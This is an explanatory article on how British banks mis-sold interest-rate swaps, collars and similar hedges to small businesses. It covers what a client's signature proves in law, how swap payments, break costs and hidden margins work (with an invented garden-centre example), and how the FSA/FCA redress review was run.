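# Mis-selling of complex financial products to clients who signed disclosures

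## What is mis-selling, and what does a client's signature settle?

Mis-selling is the sale of a financial product in breach of the duties the seller owes the client, whether or not the client later loses money. British firms have mis-sold fairly ordinary products on a very large scale, including endowment mortgages, personal pensions, and payment protection insurance, which is meant to cover a borrower's repayments. Firms paid £22.2 billion in redress to more than 12 million customers for payment protection insurance alone between April 2011 and November 2015, according to *Financial services mis-selling* (2016), a report by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending auditor.

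Banks and brokers in several countries also sold more complex products. Small businesses bought interest-rate swaps (contracts to exchange fixed for floating interest payments on an agreed sum), towns and counties took structured loans, and households took mortgages whose repayments could jump. Clients signed documents that set out the terms and risks, and often a statement that they had understood them. Many lost heavily. In *Interest Rate Hedging Products* (2013), Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) examined 173 sales of swaps and similar products to small businesses without specialist knowledge and found that over 90% broke at least one of its rules. The sample was small and weighted towards complex cases. The full review covered more than 18,000 sales, and about 80% of them ended in an offer of redress, according to *Interest rate hedging products (IRHP)* (2016), a page by the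 Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which replaced the FSA in 2013.

A client could sign a paper confirming that the risks were clear, and a regulator could still find later that the bank had sold the product improperly. Both can be right because a signature proves only some things about a sale. A similar question now arises outside finance about what approval proves when people approve plans drafted by AI systems without being able to check every step. If a signature was weak evidence that a swap suited the business, approval may be weak evidence that a plan is sound, though people approving plans may have ways to test and reverse them that swap clients lacked.

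### What counts as mis-selling

The FSA used "mis-selling" to mean "a failure to deliver fair outcomes for consumers". Its *Risks to customers from financial incentives* (2013), guidance on how firms should pay their sales staff, lists those outcomes. Firms should treat customers fairly. Customers should understand the product's key features and know whether the seller is giving them advice or only information. The information should be clear, fair and not misleading, and good enough for an informed decision. Customers who buy on advice should get a recommendation that suits them. Almost all of these outcomes concern how the sale is conducted rather than how the product performs afterwards.

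A bad outcome is therefore not the same as mis-selling. Suppose a hotel owner with a floating-rate loan fixes her rate in 2007 because a sharp rise would close the hotel. The bank has explained that she will pay more than her competitors if rates fall, and that leaving the contract early may cost a great deal. Rates then collapse and she pays heavily for years, but this is bad luck, because the bank sold the product properly. If the bank had never mentioned the cost of leaving and rates had risen, it would have mis-sold the product even though she saved money.

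Under the FSA's terms of redress for swap customers, reviewers first decided whether the sale had broken the rules, and then what the customer would have done if the bank had followed them. A customer who would have bought no hedge could leave the contract free of charge and get every payment back. One who would have bought a simpler product received the difference in payments. One who would have bought the same product anyway, or who had lost nothing, received nothing, even though the sale had broken the rules.

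In practice, mis-selling can be hard to separate from bad results, because people rarely complain about a product that made them money. The FSA noted in *Interest rate hedging products*, the 2012 announcement of its first findings, that banks sold most of the British swaps between 2005 and 2008, just before interest rates fell to historic lows. Had rates gone up, the same sales might have drawn little attention. One firm told the National Audit Office that firms had grown reluctant to launch new products, since a product that turned out not to suit some buyers might later count as mis-sold. That fear makes sense only if regulators judge by hindsight. The definition of mis-selling doesn't allow them to, but a reviewer who knows the outcome may find it hard to ignore.

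Fraud requires dishonesty, but a salesman who believes in his product can still mis-sell it by failing to ask what the client needs. Pay schemes are often the cause of mis-selling. The FSA reviewed 22 firms in 2010 and 2011 and found that 20 had bonus schemes with features that made it more likely. At one, staff who reached a target for protection policies could have their bonuses multiplied by up to eight, backdated for the whole month. Some staff under that sort of pressure will distort the facts, and at some point this becomes fraud. But the regulator did not have to prove fraud to find that a sale had broken its rules.

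The remaining category is the bad bargain, in which a buyer pays too much or accepts harsh terms and the seller had no duty to warn them. The leading English case on signatures arose from such a bargain.

### What a signature does in law

Harriet L'Estrange, who kept a café in Llandudno, Wales, agreed to buy a cigarette machine from two travelling salesmen. She signed the order form without reading it. A clause in very small print excluded every warranty that the law would otherwise have read into the sale. The machine jammed and mechanics could not fix it, so she stopped paying and sued. She won in the county court and lost on appeal. In *L'Estrange v. F. Graucob, Limited* (1934), the Divisional Court held that the terms of a contractual document bind anyone who signs it, unless there was fraud or misrepresentation, and that "it is wholly immaterial whether he has read the document or not".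 Lord Justice Maugham agreed with some regret and wished that the clause had not been in such small print. Alfred Denning, who argued the seller's case as a young barrister, became one of England's best-known judges and came to regard the decision as wrong.

Parliament has since restricted such exclusion clauses where the buyer is a consumer, and Miss L'Estrange would win on the same facts today. The general rule survives, above all between businesses, and its fullest recent defence is the High Court of Australia's decision in *Toll (FGCT) Pty Limited v Alphapharm Pty Limited* (2004). A carrier had let a consignment of influenza vaccine reach the wrong temperature. An officer of the company that hired the carrier had signed a credit application with the carrier's conditions on the back, one of which excluded liability for damage. A request to read the conditions appeared directly above his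 signature, but he had not read them. The lower courts held that the carrier should have done more to bring the conditions to his notice. The High Court disagreed and held that the conditions bound his company.

The judges wrote that when people sign a document they know has legal effect, a reasonable reader will conclude that they either have read and approved the contents or are "willing to take the chance of being bound by those contents". Other people act on that conclusion, and a third party who comes across the document cannot know what the signer was thinking and should not have to find out. The judges quoted an earlier Australian chief justice who feared that any weakening of the rule would make "chaos of every-day business transactions". They also cited a Victorian case in which an illiterate drover signed a railway's contract and the court held his employer to it. Most common-law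 countries now have statutes that allow courts to relieve hardship in individual cases, and the judges saw this as a reason to keep the rule strict wherever those statutes do not apply.

Fraud, misrepresentation, duress and some kinds of mistake can undo a signature. So can the narrow plea of *non est factum*, in which the signer claims that the document is not his deed at all. Misrepresentation is the ground most likely to help the buyer of a complex product, because his understanding of it may come largely from what the salesman said.

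The judges in the Australian case also considered a question raised by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who asked whether a signature is conclusive evidence of agreement or is itself the act of agreeing. If the law treats signing as agreeing, proof that the signer never read the page is irrelevant. But if a signature is evidence of something further, such as an informed decision, other evidence may outweigh it.

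### What people take a signature to show

Outside court, people who point to a client's signature usually want it to prove that the client read the document, understood it, agreed to its terms, and accepted the risk. Often all four are true, as they probably are when someone goes through a short lease with a friend before signing it. But some can be true while others are false, and this happens easily with complex products.

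In the account given in *Bailey & Anor v Barclays Bank Plc*, an English case about a swap, a Barclays employee warned Mr Bailey, a customer with overdrafts, that interest rates were "going to go through the roof", and recommended a swap as protection. Mr Bailey did not know such products, and after some explanation he took the swap to be a kind of insurance policy against rising rates. On 1 February 2007 he signed a customer agreement at the employee's request, "to get the ball rolling".

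If that account is right, it hardly matters whether Mr Bailey read the agreement, because he had already misunderstood the product in the way that matters. A person who buys insurance and never makes a claim loses only the premium, whereas a client with a swap has to keep paying the fixed rate when market rates fall, and may owe a large sum for leaving early. Mr Bailey could not knowingly accept a risk he did not know about. He did sign the agreement, but he accepted that risk only in the limited sense that the High Court of Australia described, by taking his chance on whatever the document contained.

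That thin sense is enough to settle which terms bind the client, but not whether the seller did its job. When the FSA examined the swap sales, it treated the paperwork as one piece of evidence among several. The banks had to consider what each customer already knew about such products, what the bank and the customer had told each other, how complex the product was, and what information the customer received and when. In one case in the FSA's pilot, the contract let the bank end it after five years, and the customer came to believe that he could also leave then without cost. His recollection, considered with the other evidence, showed that the bank had misled him. The faults the FSA had listed in 2012 included a failure to find out whether customers understood the risk.

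The FSA's test was whether it was reasonable to conclude that the customer could have understood the product's features and risks. A bank that had explained everything plainly and in good time to a customer capable of following it would pass, even if the customer never read the papers. Neither the contract rule nor the FSA's test requires actual understanding, though the FSA's test does require the seller to make it possible.

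### Three ways of dividing responsibility

Somebody has to work out whether a product is right for the client, and legal systems have placed that task in three different ways.

The oldest view makes the buyer responsible for understanding the document. A person who does not understand it should not sign, and the seller may assume that anyone who does sign has looked after his own interests. This worked tolerably well in the Australian vaccine case, where the officer could have read the fifteen conditions, taken advice on them or compared them with those of other carriers, and the terms were common in the refrigerated transport trade. The rule costs little to apply and gives third parties certainty. But it assumes that a careful buyer could have protected himself by reading, which is doubtful for some of the products that banks sold to small firms. The FSA said that the structured collar,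 a hedge that could make the client pay more when rates fell below a set level, required "a very finely balanced judgement" from the customer, which a café owner may have no way to make even after reading every line of the contract.

Under the second arrangement, the seller must disclose and the client then decides. For a swap, this meant that the bank had to describe the features, benefits and risks fairly and comprehensibly, in good time before the sale, including any potential cost of leaving early. This arrangement respects the client's freedom to choose and asks the seller only for what the seller already knows. However, sellers can come to treat handing over documents as their whole duty. Some consumer and industry representatives told the National Audit Office that the FCA relied too heavily on detailed disclosure requirements and paid too little attention to whether consumers understood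 what they were buying. The auditors recommended that the FCA assess an approach in which firms would test customers' understanding directly. Clients would still make the decision, but firms would no longer assume that a client who had signed a disclosure understood it.

The rules may instead require the seller to judge whether a product fits the client. Under this suitability duty, the seller must learn about the client's finances, aims and experience, and recommend only what suits them. Stricter duties of loyalty build on this duty. A signature matters least here, since a client's consent to an unsuitable recommendation does not make it suitable. The argument for this arrangement is that the expert is equipped to make the judgement. But experts are often paid to sell, as in the bonus schemes described above. They may also know the product well but the client poorly, and someone has to pay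 for learning about the client. The National Audit Office observed that consumers end up paying for regulation through firms' fees and charges.

The choice between the second and third arrangements depends mainly on the factual question of whether clients can use good information once they have it. If they can, disclosure costs less and leaves them freer, but if they can't, it mainly produces signed forms.

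### Advised and non-advised sales

Under British rules, who had to judge whether a product suited the client depended on whether the seller gave advice. In an advised sale, the seller recommends a product to a particular client. At the time of the swap sales, a bank that did so had to gather information about the client and take reasonable steps to ensure that the recommendation was suitable. In a non-advised sale, the seller is said to give only information. The bank still had to inform the client fairly, but the client had to judge whether the product was suitable. A bank therefore had good reason to prefer that a meeting count as information rather than advice.

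Clients often could not tell information from advice. A banker who describes three hedges but spends the most time on one may think he is only informing the customer, who may hear a recommendation. In 2012, the FSA reported poor practices that included "non advised sales straying into advice".

Crestsign, a small family company, had a dispute with its banks over a ten-year swap it took out alongside a five-year loan. The law firm RPC's *Crestfallen claimants* recounts that the managing director, Mr Parker, described himself as "particularly stupid" about hedging products, which he said he did not really understand. The bank's representative promised to lay out all the options, outlined several, proposed some of them in writing, and enclosed a risk paper and two sets of standard terms. The judge found that the banks had given advice, and that it would have been negligent if they had owed a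 duty of care, but that they owed none. A lawyer quoted by Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, attributed the result to the banks' standard clauses, which defined the relationship as one without advice.

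## How does an interest-rate swap work, and where does the seller earn its profit?

When the contract rules out advice, as Crestsign's did, the client has to judge the product from a description. A description of a swap can be short and complete because simple arithmetic determines the payments, but the client will find it much harder to tell whether the price is fair.

The firm and figures in this example are invented. A family company that runs a garden centre borrows £3 million for ten years and pays only interest until the end. The interest rate is the Bank of England's base rate plus 1.5 percentage points. Base rate is 5.5 per cent, so the loan costs 7 per cent, or £210,000 a year. The directors fear that base rate will rise, and their bank sells them a ten-year swap at 6 per cent on the same sum.

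### The payments

The swap is a second contract and does not change the loan. The firm promises to pay the bank 6 per cent a year on £3 million, and the bank promises to pay the firm base rate on the same amount. The £3 million, called the notional, is used only to calculate these payments and never changes hands. A swap's notional can be much larger than its market value. Skarr (2004), in *The Fundamentals of Interest Rate Swaps*, a guide for public bodies in California, put the notional of the world's interest-rate swaps at $111 trillion at the end of 2003 and their market value at about $4 trillion.

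On each payment date the two sides settle only the difference between the fixed rate and base rate. With base rate at 5.5 per cent, the firm owes the bank half a point, or £15,000 a year, in addition to £210,000 of loan interest. If base rate rises to 8 per cent, the loan costs £285,000, but the bank pays the firm two points, or £60,000. If base rate falls to 0.5 per cent, the loan costs only £60,000, but the firm pays the bank £165,000 under the swap. The firm's total is £225,000 a year in each case, or 7.5 per cent of the loan. Base rate cancels out because the firm pays it on the loan and receives it on the swap, which leaves the fixed 6 per cent plus the loan's 1.5-point margin.

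The total stays at 7.5 per cent only while the two contracts match. The swap fixes only base rate, so the firm's costs can still rise if the loan agreement lets the bank raise its 1.5-point margin. They can also rise if the loan follows a different floating rate from the swap, a mismatch that Skarr calls basis risk.

The firm has the certainty it wanted. But at a base rate of 0.5 per cent, almost three-quarters of its yearly bill comes from the swap, and repaying the loan would not end those payments.

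### The cost of leaving early

Suppose base rate falls to 0.5 per cent after one year and the directors want to end the swap. The bank is entitled to 6 per cent for nine more years. If it released the firm and signed a nine-year swap with someone else, it would get the current market rate, say 3.5 per cent. That rate is well above base rate because dealers expect base rate to recover over the nine years. The bank would lose 2.5 points a year on £3 million, or £75,000 a year.

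Nine payments of £75,000 come to £675,000, but money due in later years is worth less than money today. The present value of a fixed yearly payment is

$$PV = C \times \frac{1-(1+r)^{-n}}{r}$$

where *C* is the yearly payment, *r* the interest rate used for discounting and *n* the number of years. With £75,000, 3.5 per cent and nine years, the answer is about £571,000. This is the break cost, and it is nearly a fifth of the loan.

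In principle, the break cost is the value today of the extra £75,000 a year the firm would otherwise pay compared with a newcomer to the market, rather than a penalty. If the nine-year rate had instead risen to 8 per cent, the bank would owe the firm about £375,000 for ending the swap. A break cost is difficult for a small company because it may have to find the whole sum at once, just when it wants to sell a property or move to another lender.

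The FCA's *IRHP* (2016), a page of redress examples, includes the real case of a business that had fixed its payments at £5,000 a month for ten years. Leaving early would have cost it £200,000, or 40 months of payments. The barrister Riley Smith (2017) wrote of exit charges of hundreds of thousands of pounds, sometimes millions, that threatened the survival of businesses.

The bank also has some discretion over the exit price. Skarr says dealers commonly add a further markup when a client leaves. In the example, each tenth of a percentage point that the bank took off the 3.5 per cent market rate would add about £23,000 to the bill. Large companies have trouble with this too. Madigan, in *Corporates complain about transparency of unwinds*, reported that corporate clients saw exit prices vary massively and could not get a breakdown.

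Some borrowers had the same exposure without signing a swap, because banks also sold fixed-rate loans with the hedge built into the loan agreement. The FCA's *Lessons Learned Review*, an independent report by the barrister John Swift on how the regulator handled the swap sales, explains that the break cost on them worked in the same way. The law treated these loans as ordinary commercial lending, so they fell outside the regulator's remit.

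### When the swap outlasts the loan

If the loan instead runs for five years and the swap for ten, the firm repays the £3 million at the end of year five and owes no more interest, but the swap continues. If base rate is then 0.5 per cent, the firm pays the bank £165,000 a year, with no low-rate loan to offset it. If base rate is 8 per cent, the bank pays the firm £60,000 a year. With no debt to hedge, the firm is betting for those five years that base rate will stay above 6 per cent.

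The same thing happens in part when the borrower repays gradually. If the loan is down to £2 million and the notional is still £3 million, a third of the swap is a bet. The FSA called this mismatch over-hedging and listed it among the faults it found in 2012. Swift's report also mentions swaps that lasted well beyond the underlying loans.

A long swap on a short loan can make sense for a borrower who is sure to renew the loan and wants to fix the cost of the renewal too. If the swap ended with the original loan, the borrower would need a new one at whatever rate then prevailed. But this depends on the borrower wanting to renew and a lender agreeing.

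### The margin inside the rate

When a swap begins, one fixed rate gives the two sides' expected payments the same present value, so a swap signed at that rate is worth nothing to either party. According to Skarr, dealers calculate nearly the same rate because they use the same market prices and similar models. They then add a markup, which "varies greatly" from one dealer to the next.

Say the fair rate for the garden centre's swap is 5.75 per cent. The firm pays 6 per cent, so it overpays by a quarter of a point, or £7,500 a year, which comes to about £58,000 over ten years when discounted at 5 per cent. The swap is therefore worth about minus £58,000 to the firm on the day the directors sign, and this is its initial negative market value. The amount appears on no invoice because the firm pays it through the fixed rate. Allen & Overy's *Bank must disclose initial negative market value of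 swaps in two-party scenarios* reports that Germany's highest civil court equates this value with the bank's gross margin, meaning the costs and profit built into the terms. In an earlier German case, a more elaborate swap that Deutsche Bank had recommended to a manufacturer was worth minus €80,000 to the client on the trading date, according to Mondaq's *Deutsche Bank Liable in Misselling Suit About Spread Ladder Swaps*.

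A bank does not necessarily gain what its client loses on a swap, though clients who lose money often suppose it does. The bank can protect itself by signing the opposite swap with another dealer at 5.75 per cent. When base rate is 0.5 per cent, it collects £165,000 a year from the garden centre, passes on £157,500 and keeps £7,500. When base rate is 8 per cent, it collects £67,500 from the other dealer, pays the garden centre £60,000 and again keeps £7,500. A bank that hedges this way profits from making the sale, whichever way rates move, so long as the client can pay.

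The bank's profit depends on the size and length of the swap. A five-year swap at the same markup would earn it about £32,000 instead of £58,000, so the bank has a reason to prefer the longer contract whether or not the client needs it. A client who leaves early still pays the markup for the nine remaining years, in one payment that makes up about £57,000 of the £571,000 break cost.

Banks value their swaps at market prices, so they can record the margin in their books straight away. In the Commons debate in Parallel Parliament's *Hidden Credit Liabilities* (2026), one speaker described an allegation that bank staff had recorded up-front profits on swaps behind fixed-rate loans and earned personal commissions on them. The speaker called the allegation serious and said the FCA had been right to investigate.

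Some of the margin covers the real cost of the risk that the client fails. After rates fall, the garden centre's swap is an asset worth over half a million pounds to the bank. If the firm fails, the bank may lose that asset while still owing payments to the other dealer. Chatham Financial, which advises borrowers on hedging, accepts the banks' argument that the mid-market rate (the fair rate before any markup) understates their cost of providing a swap. Margins can also be very thin. ISDA, the derivatives industry's trade association, had three investment firms test the market for plain swaps. It found little difference between the best and worst quotes, and very modest profits for dealers on clients who post collateral. Those clients compare prices as part of their business, however, while small borrowers rarely post collateral or shop around.

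The best measurements of what less expert clients pay come from a related market, currency derivatives. *Discriminatory Pricing of Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (Hau, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2019) used regulatory data on those sold to non-financial companies. The quarter of clients with the lowest transaction costs paid less than 0.02 per cent, while the client at the 90th percentile paid 0.5 per cent. Dealers charged less sophisticated clients more, but the gap vanished when clients used platforms on which several dealers quote at once. Interest-rate swaps for small firms are a different product, so the figures don't carry over directly, but the study suggests that a good part of the markup depended on the client's knowledge and its access to quotes from other dealers.

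### Caps, collars and structured collars

The garden centre could have protected itself in other ways, such as buying a cap. Under a cap, the bank pays the firm the excess whenever base rate is above an agreed level, say 6 per cent. The firm pays a premium for this, here £150,000, usually at the start, although the law firm Irwin Mitchell says in *Interest Rate Hedging* that lenders sometimes agree to stagger it. A lower agreed level costs more. Once the firm has paid the premium, it owes nothing further however far rates fall, and there is no break cost. This is close to the insurance policy that Mr Bailey, the Barclays customer, thought he was getting.

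A collar removes the premium by having the firm give the bank a floor in exchange for a cap. If the cap is 6.5 per cent and the floor is 5 per cent, for example, the firm pays the bank the difference whenever base rate is below 5 per cent. Swift's report says that customers ordinarily sold a floor only as part of such a package, to avoid paying for the cap.

A structured collar charges the customer more when the interest rate falls below the floor. In the version the report describes, the customer pays twice the shortfall. In this example, the garden centre gets a lower ceiling of 6 per cent in return, and the floor stays at 5 per cent. The table shows what each arrangement costs in a year, including the interest on the loan.

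| Arrangement | Paid at signing | Base rate 8% | Base rate 5.5% | Base rate 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedge | nothing | £285,000 | £210,000 | £60,000 |
| Swap at 6% | nothing | £225,000 | £225,000 | £225,000 |
| Cap at 6% | £150,000 | £225,000 | £210,000 | £60,000 |
| Collar, 5% to 6.5% | nothing | £240,000 | £210,000 | £195,000 |
| Structured collar, 5% to 6% | nothing | £225,000 | £210,000 | £330,000 |

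With no hedge, the firm bears the risk of a rise in rates and keeps the benefit of a fall. All four products move most or all of the risk of a rise to the bank, which can pass it on to other dealers. They differ in what the firm gives up. The buyer of a cap can lose only the premium. The swap client gives up every gain from lower rates, and the collar client gives up the gains below the floor. The structured collar adds a new risk, because below 5 per cent the firm's total bill rises by a point for every point that base rate falls. Central banks tend to cut rates when trade is poor, so the bill would probably peak in a bad year for the garden centre. In another of the FCA's real examples, a small business with a five-year structured collar saw its monthly payments rise when interest rates fell sharply. Its bank later refunded £100,000 of those collar payments.

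Products with nothing to pay at the start sell best because the client sees no immediate bill. A director worried about rising rates can buy a cap for £150,000 or a collar with no upfront premium, and the collar will cost him money only if rates fall. In exchange for the cap within the collar, the firm promises to pay the bank if rates fall below a floor. The bank can set that floor so that the firm's promise is worth more than the cap, and the difference is the bank's margin. A cap sold on its own also includes a margin, but the client can compare its premium with another bank's quote.

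### What the client would need to know

A brochure could list every payment in the table clearly and honestly, and the client would still not know whether the price was fair. "You pay 6 per cent and receive base rate" is equally accurate whether the fair rate that morning is 5.9 per cent or 5 per cent, because the fair rate depends on the market and doesn't appear in the contract. To judge the price, the directors would need to know the fair rate, convert the gap between it and the 6 per cent they pay into a present value, and have some idea of a reasonable charge for their credit risk.

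Small print such as the convention for counting days can also change a swap's value substantially, according to *Mis-sold Interest Rate Hedges*, a post by SLCG Economic Consulting, which reviews such products for clients. If the garden centre paid its 6 per cent on a 360-day year instead of a 365-day one, it would owe £2,500 more a year, with a total present value of about £19,000.

A client can avoid some of this problem without doing any mathematics. Skarr recommends asking several dealers to bid and hiring an adviser, who charges one to five hundredths of a percentage point a year. That advice was for public bodies, and an adviser might not take on a £3 million deal for such a fee. A small firm may also have little choice of dealer, especially where its lender requires a hedge as a condition of the loan, as happened in the FCA's £200,000 case.

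From 2013, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, required dealers to tell clients a swap's mid-market value, which excludes the dealer's profit and costs, before they signed. Dealers also had to offer clients an analysis of how the swap would perform in various scenarios, including severe ones. Both duties ended on 29 January 2026. In *Revisions to Business Conduct and Swap Documentation Requirements for Swap Dealers* (2025), the CFTC concluded that disclosing the mid-market value was burdensome and delayed trades, and that scenario analysis was of little use to clients. Industry bodies had told the regulator that clients almost never asked for the analysis. All four comment letters broadly supported the change, and none defended the old duties.

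That is decent evidence that the experienced users who dominate the market didn't need the help. It is weaker evidence about a borrower like the garden centre, who might not ask for an analysis because he doesn't know what it would reveal. The disclosure also tended to come late. While the rule was in force, Chatham Financial pointed out that a borrower might learn of a 0.3-point markup only at the closing, when it was probably too late to object without delaying the loan.

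Collars are harder still to judge, because the value of a cap or a floor depends on how much rates are likely to move over ten years, which dealers estimate with models. Even finance officers can find swap pricing opaque. *Swap Math* (2011), a seminar that California's debt commission (CDIAC) prepared for local governments, began by acknowledging that many of them saw it as a "black box". A director of the garden centre could know every figure in the table and still be unable to tell whether £150,000 was a reasonable premium, or whether the floor he gave the bank was worth more than the cap he got in return.

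## What happened when British banks sold swaps to small businesses?

Between 2001 and 2011, British banks sold about 30,000 interest-rate hedges to customers in the class that the regulator's rules protected most. Many of these customers could not work out what an interest-rate floor was worth. Sales surged between 2005 and 2008, according to Swift's report for the FCA, and four banks (Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds and RBS) made 90% of them. Some banks had lowered the minimum loan size for a hedge, which brought in smaller borrowers. When interest rates collapsed, thousands of firms found that they were paying far more than the market rate and would owe large sums if they ended the hedges early.

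The FSA had heard of possible mis-selling by March 2010 but took two more years to see a pattern. Swaps fell within its remit, but most of the loans that came with them did not, and the FCA (2021) said in its published reply to Swift that this had made the problem harder to spot. Few of the early complaints succeeded. Mr Justice Freedman (2025) described in his High Court judgment, *APPG v FCA*, how pressure grew in March 2012, when the Telegraph newspapers ran a series on affected businesses and more than 40 MPs took up the cause. At that point the FSA still assumed that banks had mis-sold about 5% of the hedges.

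### The findings of June 2012

FSA staff spent two months reading sales files and complaints, reviewing telephone calls and talking to more than 100 customers. In June 2012 the FSA announced that it had found "serious failings" and listed five poor practices: badly explained exit costs, failure to check that customers understood the risks, advice given in sales that were meant to be non-advised, hedges that were larger or lasted longer than the loan, and sales rewards that encouraged these practices. The banks had also kept poor records.

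These faults made each other worse. A customer who had heard little about break costs had no reason to ask for a shorter swap, which would have earned the bank less. If he thought the bank was advising him, he also had less reason to seek advice elsewhere.

The FSA could have used its legal powers to force the banks to pay, but its staff thought they had read too few files to prove how widespread the mis-selling was. The process would also have been slow, and some customers were already going bankrupt. Most customers had few other ways to seek compensation. As Freedman explained, the regulator's conduct rules gave a right to sue to private individuals, but not to companies acting in the course of business. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes without a court, took complaints only from firms with fewer than ten employees and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2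 million.

So the FSA negotiated an agreement, which the four large banks signed in June 2012 and five smaller ones signed in July. The banks agreed to stop marketing structured collars to retail clients and to compensate every eligible customer who had bought one, without asking whether the sale had broken a rule. They also agreed to review each sale of a swap or simple collar to an eligible customer, and to review the sale of a cap only if the customer complained. Eligible customers were those the FSA regarded as non-sophisticated, a limit that later caused the longest dispute of the affair.

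Each bank reviewed its own sales. An independent reviewer, usually a large accounting, consulting or law firm, then checked every case. The bank appointed the reviewer and the FSA approved the choice. If the bank and the reviewer disagreed, the reviewer's conclusion prevailed, and the FSA saw reviewers overrule banks during the trial run. Dissatisfied customers could not appeal to an independent body, and the courts later held that they could not challenge a reviewer's decisions by judicial review. Swift thought that a right of appeal would have prevented or eased much of the discontent that customers described to him.

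### The pilot review and the standard on break costs

Between August 2012 and January 2013, the banks tested the method on small samples, with each of the four largest taking between 10 and 50 cases. The FSA examined 173 sales from eight banks and found breaches in over 90% of them, far above its original guess of 5%. It also checked another 133 cases to see whether the banks were applying the eligibility test properly. The FSA had warned that the 173 sales might not be representative, but Swift concluded after the full review that the sample had been "remarkably accurate".

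The agreement set nine standards for judging a sale. Among other things, the bank had to inform the customer fairly, make only suitable recommendations, and explain the possible consequences of a hedge that was larger or lasted longer than the loan.

The second standard, on break costs, mattered most. Before the contract, the bank had to tell the customer about any break costs that might arise, in terms the customer could follow and that were "fair, clear and not misleading". The FSA did not require the eventual figure, which nobody could know in advance. In guidance to the reviewers, which Swift quotes, the FSA said that a bank could comply by explaining what a break cost was and how one might apply to the customer. Alternatively, it could show the possible scale by giving an indicative figure or explaining how to calculate one. The banks pressed the FSA to weaken this standard, and it refused.

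A bank could easily have met this requirement, because it had to value its swaps regularly for its own accounts and could have worked out a few examples for the customer. Yet the FSA found that in a high proportion of the pilot sales, customers had too little information to understand how large the break cost might be. In some cases, the break cost was more than 40% of the loan.

The reviewers also asked customers for their account of the sale, and this sometimes changed the result. One customer produced a document, missing from the bank's file, that showed how poorly the bank had explained the break costs. Another said that he had not wanted the hedge and that the bank had wrongly told him the loan depended on it. His account supported other evidence in the file.

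### How the banks worked out redress

Redress depended on what the customer would have bought from a bank that followed the rules. For example, the business with the £200,000 break cost needed some kind of hedge because its lender required one. The reviewer agreed with the bank that if the business had understood the break cost, it would still have fixed its payments, but for five years instead of ten.

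The bank cancelled the swap without charge. According to the FCA, it also refunded £17,000, the difference between what the business had paid and what it would have paid on a five-year swap ending in 2012. The bank added £3,000 in interest and returned £200 in charges. The refund was small because the shorter swap would also have kept payments high during most of the years when rates were low. If the reviewer had decided that the business would have bought a cap, the refund would probably have been much larger, even though the bank's fault would have been the same.

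Reviewers could not know what a customer would have done years earlier, so the FSA told them to presume that a properly informed customer who wanted a hedge would have chosen a simple one. They were also to presume that the customer would have refused any product whose break cost could exceed 7.5% of the hedged amount in a "pessimistic but plausible" scenario. For the garden centre's £3 million swap, the limit would be £225,000, less than half the £571,000 break cost in the earlier example. A reviewer who thought the fall in rates in that example was plausible would therefore presume that the directors would have turned down the ten-year swap.

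Customers could also claim for further losses, such as overdraft charges, if the breach had caused those losses and they were reasonably foreseeable when it happened. Banks normally added simple interest of 8 per cent a year to refunds.

The banks and reviewers examined 30,784 sales. They excluded 10,577 because they classed the customers as sophisticated, leaving 20,207 sales to non-sophisticated customers. About a tenth of those customers opted out. Customers accepted around 14,000 offers of redress, and the banks paid £2.2 billion, or roughly £157,000 for each accepted offer. In the great majority of cases, the banks either cancelled the hedge and refunded all the payments or replaced it with a cap. The FSA had hoped the banks would finish within a year, but they took about three. Running the scheme cost them another £920 million, about 42p for every pound of redress.

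Swift judged that the results were fair overall for the customers the scheme covered, and probably better than they could have obtained elsewhere. Neither the FSA nor the FCA took enforcement action against any bank or individual over the sales, partly from fear of disrupting the scheme. Swift thought the regulator should have investigated the causes of the mis-selling while the scheme was running, because questions about sales incentives and internal controls went unanswered. The FCA later attributed the mis-selling to product design, incentives and weak controls within the banks.

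### Did the reviewers judge with hindsight?

The reviewers applied the rules in force on the date of each sale and asked what the bank had told the customer beforehand. If they had instead condemned sales because rates later fell, the banks could have objected strongly that hardly anyone in 2006 foresaw interest rates close to zero, and that a salesman should not have to warn customers about something he had no reason to expect.

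A bank can explain a break cost without forecasting interest rates. Suppose the garden centre's directors had asked, before signing at 6 per cent, what they would owe if they left the swap after a year and the market rate for the remaining nine years was 5 per cent. That is only three-quarters of a point below the fair rate on the day they signed. The answer is about £213,000. Even a bank that expected rates to rise could have given them this figure, and they would then have known most of what they needed to know about the danger.

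Hindsight affected who received money, and how much, because only customers with losses were paid. That is normal for compensation, which is meant to repair losses, not to punish. It was harder for reviewers to decide what a customer would have chosen in, say, 2006, because everyone involved now knew that rates had since collapsed. Any customer would naturally believe that he would have chosen a cap or a shorter swap. The presumption about break costs also favoured the customer. Some owners who feared rising rates in 2006 might have accepted a large break cost that they fully understood, and a few probably received compensation for bad luck.

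A similar complaint applies to the automatic payments for structured collars, since nobody had to show that a particular salesman had done anything wrong. The FSA's reason was that the product was too complex for these customers, which was already true on the day of the sale. The objection therefore has some force against the amounts the banks paid, but little against the finding that they broke the rules.

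### Who counted as sophisticated

The FSA's first proposal, in June 2012, had no limit on customer size. A bank would have had to compensate any retail client who had bought a structured collar, unless it could show that the client truly understood the risks. It would also have had to review its other sales to retail clients. Three of the four large banks wanted a test that would exclude more sophisticated customers, whatever they had bought. The FSA agreed to this between the evening of 26 June and the following morning.

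Under the resulting test, a customer was sophisticated if it met at least two of three conditions: turnover above £6.5 million, a balance sheet above £3.26 million, and more than 50 employees. These figures came from company law, which uses them to decide which companies may file simpler accounts. A bank could also exclude a smaller customer by showing that the customer had the knowledge and experience to understand the product.

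The pilot showed that a business's size was a poor guide to its knowledge of derivatives. A farmer with valuable land and many seasonal workers could fail the test for redress without knowing anything about derivatives, while a small subsidiary of a multinational company could pass. The FSA changed the rules in January 2013 after pressure from small-business campaigners on one side and, on the other, from the banks and the Treasury, then the main shareholder in two of them. The new rules admitted farmers and similar businesses whose hedges totalled £10 million or less, counted the size of the whole corporate group, and excluded any customer with hedges above £10 million.

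Swift concluded that the FSA had been wrong to limit the scheme in this way. The FSA's own rules put all these customers in one class, and the banks owed every member of that class the same duties. Swift accepted that a regulator may treat members of a class differently if it has a good reason backed by evidence, but said it should consult the people affected. He found that the FSA had not properly analysed whether the test picked out the right customers, and had not consulted adequately.

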